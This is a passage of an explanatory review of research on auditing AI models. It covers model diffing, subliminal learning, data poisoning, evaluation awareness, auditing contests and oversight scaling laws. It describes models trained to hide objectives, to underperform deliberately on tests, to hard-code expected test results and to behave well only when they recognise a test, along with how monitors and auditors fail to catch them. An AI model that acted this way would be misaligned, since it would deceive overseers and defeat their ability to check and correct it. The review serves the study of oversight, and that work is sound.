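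The narrow focus could also leave gaps. For example, an autoencoder trained only on medical text is unlikely to learn a feature for the model recognising that it is being tested, which an auditor would want to find. Its coverage of medicine may also be uneven, because about 94% of the training examples came from one collection of entrance exam questions. Its features may therefore describe exam questions better than a doctor's hurried notes. O'Neill and colleagues studied general models, so their results show the benefit of specialising the autoencoder, but not how specialising the model affects that benefit.

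### The traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves

Minder and colleagues found that simple subtraction can reveal what a model was fine-tuned on, even when the auditor has none of the training data. They studied 33 model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known behaviour so they can test methods for finding it. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F. Six were trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, six to play the guessing game with a secret word, and one to express a love of cats.

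The method has four steps:

1. Run 10,000 samples of unrelated web text through the model before and after fine-tuning.
2. Subtract the activity at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens, and average the differences over all the samples.
3. Translate each average difference into the words it most strongly suggests.
4. Add the difference to the fine-tuned model's activity while it answers unrelated requests, and read what it writes.

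Averaging removes most of what is specific to each sample and leaves what fine-tuning adds to any text. For the model trained on risky financial advice, the difference yielded words such as "stocks" and "investments". When the model was asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist with the difference added, it recommended high-growth stocks.

Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an AI agent, based on GPT-5, and asked it to work out what each model had trained on. Other agents could only chat with the original and fine-tuned models. A second model graded the agents' answers from 1 to 5.

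| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Identified the broad subject (grade 2 or above) | Identified much of the detail (grade 4 or above) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activity differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Blasi Núñez and colleagues reran the comparison on three Qwen models trained on bad advice. Agents given the activity differences averaged 3.55 out of 5, those given descriptions from the sentence-writing tool averaged 2.67, and those that could only chat averaged 1.80.

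#### Why the traces appear

Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the trace. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by representing cakes on every input. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activity that lay along δ with the base model's. All three models tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning text. Two became better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the trace hurts predictions outside the fine-tuning subject. Fine-tuning had changed the third, a Gemma model, so much that replacing its activity in any direction tended to disrupt it.

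Narrowly trained models are a poor guide to broad training, which has no single subject to leave a readable trace in the model. Researchers who compared three base models with their chat versions found almost no such trace. A method that succeeds on narrow model organisms may therefore fail on a commercial model whose behaviour comes from varied data.

Mixing web text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces, which supports this explanation. Adding one web sample for every ten fine-tuning documents had a clear effect, and with equal amounts of each, the agents no longer averaged above 2. But the Llama model also learned fewer of the false facts, which may explain part of the weakening.

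In the models trained on bad advice, mixing ordinary conversations into the training data weakened the traces but left most of the harmful behaviour. A developer could therefore unintentionally make a model harder to read without making it safer.

### How readability depends on the training method

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether how a model acquires a behaviour affects how easily researchers can find it. They trained 61 model organisms from two 1B models, using seven methods to instil three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that the versions showed each behaviour about equally often, since a stronger behaviour might itself make a version easier to read.

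They used four techniques. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. Another added the activity difference to the model, as Minder and colleagues had done. The other two translated the difference directly into likely words. They also tried sparse autoencoders, but these gave too little useful information to include in the main results.

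Versions of the same behaviour often differed widely in readability, and the ranking of training methods changed with the behaviour, the technique and the base model. Reordering the training data made little difference in the one behaviour tested, so chance variation in training probably does not explain the gaps.

Two kinds of training, both more realistic, usually made the behaviour harder to find. In one, the researchers built the behaviour into the data for the model's ordinary preference training instead of adding it afterwards. In the other, called distillation, a "student" model learned from the answers of a "teacher" that already had the behaviour.

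| How the model acquired the behaviour | Average accuracy of the activation oracle |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, as part of ordinary preference training | 10.8% |
| Distillation, all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation, teachers that learned through preference training | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a student model is harder to read because its training text looks normal. The teacher's answers mostly resemble its other writing, whereas a document written to teach false facts about cakes is unnatural throughout.

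Szablewski and colleagues' results on mixing in unrelated data conflict with those of Minder and colleagues. With an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in, the oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. The two teams used different techniques and mostly different behaviours, and only Szablewski and colleagues held the strength of the behaviour constant. Adding unrelated data may therefore make a model harder to read in some cases, but an auditor cannot assume that it will.

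### What this implies for real specialised models

Minder and colleagues also tested three models that other researchers had fine-tuned for practical use, starting from a 3B vision-language model and training on biomedical, food and aerial or satellite images. The traces were almost absent, probably because the training examples varied more. Still, an agent given only the activity differences described the training better than one that could send 50 prompts. When the first agent could also send five prompts, it often got sidetracked and lost most of this advantage. None of the agents could send images, so the test probably understates what an auditor could learn by questioning the models.

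An auditor might learn little even from a clear trace. Anyone auditing a hospital's X-ray model already knows that it was trained on X-rays. The method picks up what nearly all the training examples share, but a shortcut such as the hospital marker is useful to the model because it appears in only some images. The average difference might therefore reflect radiology in general but not the marker. To find the marker, the auditor would probably have to compare the two models on X-rays with and without it, which requires suspecting it first.

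The auditor also needs the model as it was before fine-tuning. That model is easy to get if a company fine-tuned an open-weight model, but if the company used a closed provider's service, an outsider may be unable to examine either version. In Szablewski and colleagues' tests, techniques generally worked less well without the earlier model for comparison.

Developers often train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, which is called distillation, as with the small versions of DeepSeek-R1. If the results from 1B models apply to distilled models, unwanted behaviour copied from the larger model will be especially hard to find. Nobody has yet compared the training methods on large models or with harmful behaviours.

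### Whether reading the training data is enough

If a specialised model is hard to read, an auditor might examine its training data instead. This can work very well for a visible shortcut such as the hospital marker, but some data can change a model in ways nobody could detect by reading the data.

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can pass a trait to another model through training data with no apparent connection to that trait. They called this subliminal learning. For example, a teacher model with a preference for cats generates sequences of numbers. A student model trained on these numbers can acquire the same preference if it started from the same base model as the teacher.

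A toy example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. The numbers it writes depend on a + b, and its fondness for cats depends only on b. Training the teacher to love cats raises b to 1, so a + b also rises to 1 and the teacher's numbers change slightly. A student with the same starting point is then trained to match those numbers. This raises a and b equally until they add up to 1, so b ends at 0.5, and the student has acquired half of the teacher's fondness for cats from numbers alone. In a model with a different base, fondness for cats might depend on a parameter that doesn't affect the numbers, and the same training would leave it unchanged.

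To avoid this effect, Szablewski and colleagues gave each student a different base model from its teacher's. An auditor should therefore ask what any synthetic training data contain and which model generated them.

Minder and colleagues studied a model that had acquired a preference for cats in this way. Its training data were lists of numbers, but the activity differences suggested words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the agent identified the preference without sending any prompts. Examining the model therefore revealed a preference that was not apparent in its training data, although this is a single, narrowly trained example.

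Screening training data for harmful content also has limits. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. In November, Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data to poisoned data can strengthen the poison's effect in small models.

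## Whether audits find less as models become more capable

An audit combines several kinds of evidence, and they do not all change in the same direction as models grow. Even so, there is a simple argument that audits as a whole will find less:

1. Audits rely on tests of a model's behaviour, on its written reasoning and on evidence from inside the model.
2. Each kind of evidence becomes less informative as models become more capable.
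3. Auditors' tools do not improve fast enough to make up for the loss.
4. Audits therefore find less.

Here, finding less means finding a smaller share of the faults that exist. An auditor who finds 5 of 10 faults in an old model and 3 of 4 in its successor did better the second time, despite finding fewer faults. Outsiders rarely know how many faults a model has, so the best evidence comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given faults.

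### Whether audits depend on these three kinds of evidence

The list leaves out some evidence, such as records of the training data. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 UK AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, adds the memories that AI systems store, which are currently text, and training that teaches models to be honest about their own misbehaviour. These sources have weaknesses too, since developers might switch to memory formats that people cannot read, and most honesty training is at an early stage.

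Using several methods also protects an audit against a decline in any one of them. Suppose three methods each catch half of all faults, independently of one another. Together they catch 1 − 0.5³, or 88%. If each method's rate falls to 40%, together they still catch 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. But if all three always miss the same faults, the combined rate falls from 50% to 40%. A model that recognises a test might behave well and write harmless reasoning, so behavioural tests and reviews of its reasoning would fail together.

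### Whether each kind of evidence becomes less informative

The evidence that audits find less as models become more capable is strongest for audits of written reasoning. The newest models can solve much harder problems than earlier ones without writing out their reasoning, and they can better control what they write when they do. The evidence is mixed for audits of models' internals. Individual features do not clearly become harder to name as models grow, but there are more of them to account for.

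Behaviour tests are informative only if a model behaves in the test as it would in use. Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 10% of conversations of a certain kind, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of all tests, an auditor who runs 100 of them has a 99% chance of seeing the fault. If it recognises 95%, the chance falls to 39%.

#### Recognition of tests by model size

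Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, looked for this recognition inside 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. At each layer, they subtracted a model's average activity on prompts suggesting ordinary use from its average activity on prompts suggesting a test. They then measured how well the resulting direction separated test prompts from ordinary-use prompts in a set of 400 others. Separation at the best layer improved with model size, roughly following a power law. They left out the Qwen models, which did not fit the trend, because they suspected these models had seen benchmark questions in training.

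*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used much the same method on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5, and found no sign that they had memorised the test prompts. Manek also asked each model directly whether each prompt came from a test. In both columns below, guessing would score about half.

| | Separation at the best layer (AUC) | Correct when asked |
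|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.79 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.75 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.59 | 51% |

The Qwen models show no steady trend in separation, and the larger Gemma models did worse on both measures. The highest separation, 0.87, came from a 1B Llama 3.2 model that did no better than chance when asked. Both studies report each model's best layer, which favours larger models because they usually have more layers to choose from, but Gemma's scores still fell with size.

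These measurements may also reflect a prompt's format rather than whether the model recognises a test. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on an 8B Llama model to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages. When Devbunova had the chat messages rewritten in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests because it had learned to detect the format. Training on examples whose format varied independently of whether they were tests cut this error to 7.2%, so the model's activity may contain a better signal of whether a prompt is a test. But the informal "test" prompts in that experiment all came from one collection of dialogues, so the probe may have learned to recognise that collection instead.

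The worry that audits will find less therefore rests more on evidence from the newest models than on any general rule about model size. UK AISI reports that leading models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a test without writing that it had. Auditors can make tests more like ordinary use, but this takes more work as models get better at telling the two apart.

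#### Errors that people do not notice

Even when a model behaves normally in a test, someone has to recognise its mistakes. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared older and newer versions of several model families. Early models often avoided questions they could not answer. Larger versions with more training on human feedback were more likely to give a plausible wrong answer, and people often overlooked these errors on difficult questions. At every level of difficulty, models made some mistakes and people missed some of them. In *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, an AlphaGalileo press release about the study, Schellaert concluded that user supervision is not the solution because people rely too much on models.

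The models in that study are now several generations old, and their size and training changed together, so the result is weak evidence of how often current models make such errors. It does show a lasting difficulty for auditors, who can count refusals automatically but have to know the subject to recognise a convincing mistake.

### Whether auditors' tools keep up

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that objective. They then held a contest in which four teams audited the model, and three of them found the objective.

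Auditors did worse in a harder contest, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. The other three were honest but had harmless quirks meant to mislead the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly accused all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, they classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

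That training needed only one correct example of the task to restore the full performance of both underperforming models. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding its ability. The contest had only one team of auditors, and their opponents set out to fool them, so it is a poor guide to how often audits miss accidental faults.

#### Which tools helped

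In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent instead of human auditors so that they could repeat the same audit many times. They built 56 versions of a 70B Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

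| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that wrote many openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper that set up many conversations and had the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper that wrote many questions along with the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from a general-purpose automatic audit | 30.9% |
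| Answers produced while pushing the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The improvement depended on the helper. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. In two thirds of the runs that allowed the agent to have the model continue plain text, the agent never tried it.

Tools that read or change a model's internal activity helped with only some models. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them. No tool of any kind added more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest group of models.

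Often a tool produced the right evidence and the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. But the same tool raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 on a model biased against AI regulation.

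AuditBench shows that how a model acquires a fault can matter more than which tool the auditor uses. It cannot show whether audits get harder as models become more capable, because its main results use one base model and one auditor. A more capable auditing agent might make better use of the same evidence. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than naturally occurring ones, since narrow fine-tuning tends to leave readable traces. A direct test would plant the same behaviours in models of several sizes and audit each with both a fixed set of tools and the best tools available at the time. Such a test could start with the 14B Qwen version of each model that Sheshadri and colleagues have released.

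#### When the overseer is weaker than the model

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's success depends on the gap in ability between it and the model it watches. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the overseer tries to stop it. Each model received a separate rating for each role, as in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

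p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400)),

where E_G is the overseer's rating in the game and E_H its opponent's. With equal ratings the chance is 50%, and an overseer 400 points behind wins 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then compared these game ratings with general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots.

| Game | What happens as general ability rises | Overseer's estimated success against a model 400 points more able |
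|---|---|---|
| Mafia, a party game with a hidden traitor | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate, in which a judge has to pick the correct side | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Finding a hidden fault in a program | Both sides improve, overseers more slowly | 10.0% |
| A simulated escape by an AI system | Overseers improve, the escaping AI does not | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

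The estimates already assume that overseers can work in a chain, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so a chain helps only if the task favours the overseer. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point to both roles. If equally able models are evenly matched in the two roles, one check across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time, while two checks across 200 points each both succeed 6% of the time (0.24 × 0.24). If the task gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, one check succeeds 50% of the time, and two both succeed 58% of the time (0.76 × 0.76).

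The same model shows what happens if both sides improve and the gap stays constant. Let the overseer's general ability be g and its opponent's g + d. If their ratings in the game are a_G + m_G g and a_H + m_H (g + d), then

E_H − E_G = (a_H − a_G) + m_H d + (m_H − m_G) g.

Only the last term changes as g rises. Oversight then gets easier in the three games where the overseer's skill grows faster (m_G > m_H), at least until skills level off, but harder in the programming game. Whether auditors keep up depends on the task and on whether their tools are nearly as capable as the models they audit. An outsider who examines an unreleased model with last year's best public model faces a large capability gap (d).

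These are simple games played by models following instructions, so the percentages do not predict the results of real audits. In the programming game, more capable models were better at writing a fault that worked, but no better at hiding it. Many of the faults an auditor looks for are also not deliberately hidden, such as an X-ray model's reliance on a hospital marker.

#### When the checker makes the same mistakes

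Auditors who use AI models as checkers also need those checkers to make different mistakes from the model under audit. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers to questions with four options. A checker that is wrong on a random 20% of questions, and picks among the three wrong options at random, would give the same wrong answer about 7 times. If it tends to get the same questions wrong and pick the same wrong options, it might give the same wrong answer 40 times, and the auditor would take each match as confirmation.

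*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The study grouped 130 models by performance and compared each with models of similar ability from other developers, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. It also found that choosing more varied models makes AI judges less biased. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. It also found more agreement among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base design.

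This may be partly because the questions that good models still get wrong have one wrong answer that is nearly right, which any good model would tend to choose. Either way, adding a second AI checker will help an auditor less than you would expect from its accuracy.

### What experts expect

*Loss of Oversight* is the broadest assessment of these issues. It draws on 25 expert interviews, published research and original analysis to describe more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. It concludes that oversight probably will get worse unless developers act to prevent it, and that newer methods are not yet mature enough to compensate.

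This is informed judgement and does not measure how much audits find. The ratings of how likely and how serious each problem is are the authors' own, and apply only to the period before AI can fully automate AI research. A rating of "likely" means a probability of 55 to 75%. The experts also disagreed about basic matters, including whether a model's misbehaviour in a scenario designed to tempt it means anything, and whether training a model to be honest will work outside the training environment.

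According to the report, current methods also largely work well on today's systems. In a personal note on the report, Taylor (2026) describes present oversight as fairly decent and names rising capability as the main problem, because models are getting better at evading oversight, understanding their own situation, and doing tasks that people struggle to check. Developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight relies on, so some of the decline in oversight could go unnoticed.

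### Possible responses and their costs

#### Publishing measures of monitorability

Developers could make such a loss visible by publishing the same measurements for every new model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four: how natural the reasoning text is, how faithful it is, how well a monitor detects misbehaviour, and how much more the monitor detects when it can read the reasoning. Each measurement has been reported by at least one leading developer, so all four are feasible, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each left out at least one.

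Readers would need the last two measurements together. If a monitor catches 60% of a model's misbehaviour from its actions alone and 85% when it also sees the reasoning, the reasoning adds 25 points. If the monitor catches 80% of a later model's misbehaviour from actions alone and 88% with the reasoning, the reasoning adds only 8 points, although the monitor catches more overall.

Disclosure requires developers to spend time on testing and may reveal something to competitors. It can also make the evidence less reliable, because publishing a model's raw reasoning can expose developers to outside pressure to tidy it up. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wanted to avoid that pressure. Its January 2026 issue brief recommended that developers publish monitorability scores once standard tests exist, but did not recommend publishing the raw reasoning. The proposal to give selected third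 parties access to the reasoning would avoid most of the pressure, but the public would have to trust those third parties.

#### Giving outside assessors deeper access

Results from the auditing contests support giving auditors deeper access, though they do not show that this is enough. Auditors of the underperforming models did better only when they could train those models. The three most successful tools in AuditBench worked without reading the model's internal activity, but they needed control over the exact text the model receives, including the markers that show whose turn it is. Many commercial services do not give customers that control.

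Even with deep access, 240 person-hours on five models was not enough for a reliable verdict. Developers also take a security risk when they let outsiders handle a model's parameters, and assessors who depend on a developer's permission may find it harder to publish criticism. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, make the case for accepting drawbacks like these. After a series of 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked outside computer systems, they argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that gains in capability must not weaken accountability.

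#### Choosing a model that is easier to check

A hospital may be safer with a less capable model if doctors can catch more of its errors. Suppose a large model misreads 500 of 10,000 scans and doctors reviewing its reports catch 20% of the errors, leaving 400. A smaller model that misreads 800 would be safer if its reports were clear enough for doctors to catch more than half of its errors. At 60%, 320 would remain.

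The smaller model makes more errors, and someone has to catch all of them. The hospital also cannot assume that a smaller model is easier to check. GPT-OSS 20B was easier to check than the 120B version, but very small models tend to produce poor explanations. The hospital would have to measure how many errors its own doctors catch with each model. Developers face a similar choice during training, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests they might give up a small gain in capability if it would make the model's reasoning much harder to read.

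#### Limiting perplexity

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits on their models, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to pass each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Perplexity is attractive to auditors because it is linked to how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. A week later, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, called more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

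Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, but objected to using it as the basis for a limit. Kaplan argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, because it ignores the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining, and that it is easy to game. Kaplan also argued that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

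A model's perplexity depends partly on how it divides text into tokens. Suppose two models give exactly the same probability to a page of text, but one divides the page into 100 tokens and the other into 125. If the first has a perplexity of 5, the second has a perplexity of 5^(100/125), or about 3.6, although it predicts the page no better. A shared limit would need a fixed set of texts kept out of training and a unit that does not depend on the tokens, such as perplexity per character.

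Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models have the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capability rose 52% as fast as among the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75%. If leading closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. It could make audits easier or harder. A capped model might have to write out more of its reasoning, which would help an auditor, but heavier reinforcement learning can also make models better at controlling what they write.

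The proposal has a drawback even without a cap. In an extract quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. With a cap, the public would also wait longer for the benefits of more capable models. Developers would still need a way to tell when their ability to monitor models had reached the milestone, because perplexity does not measure that ability.
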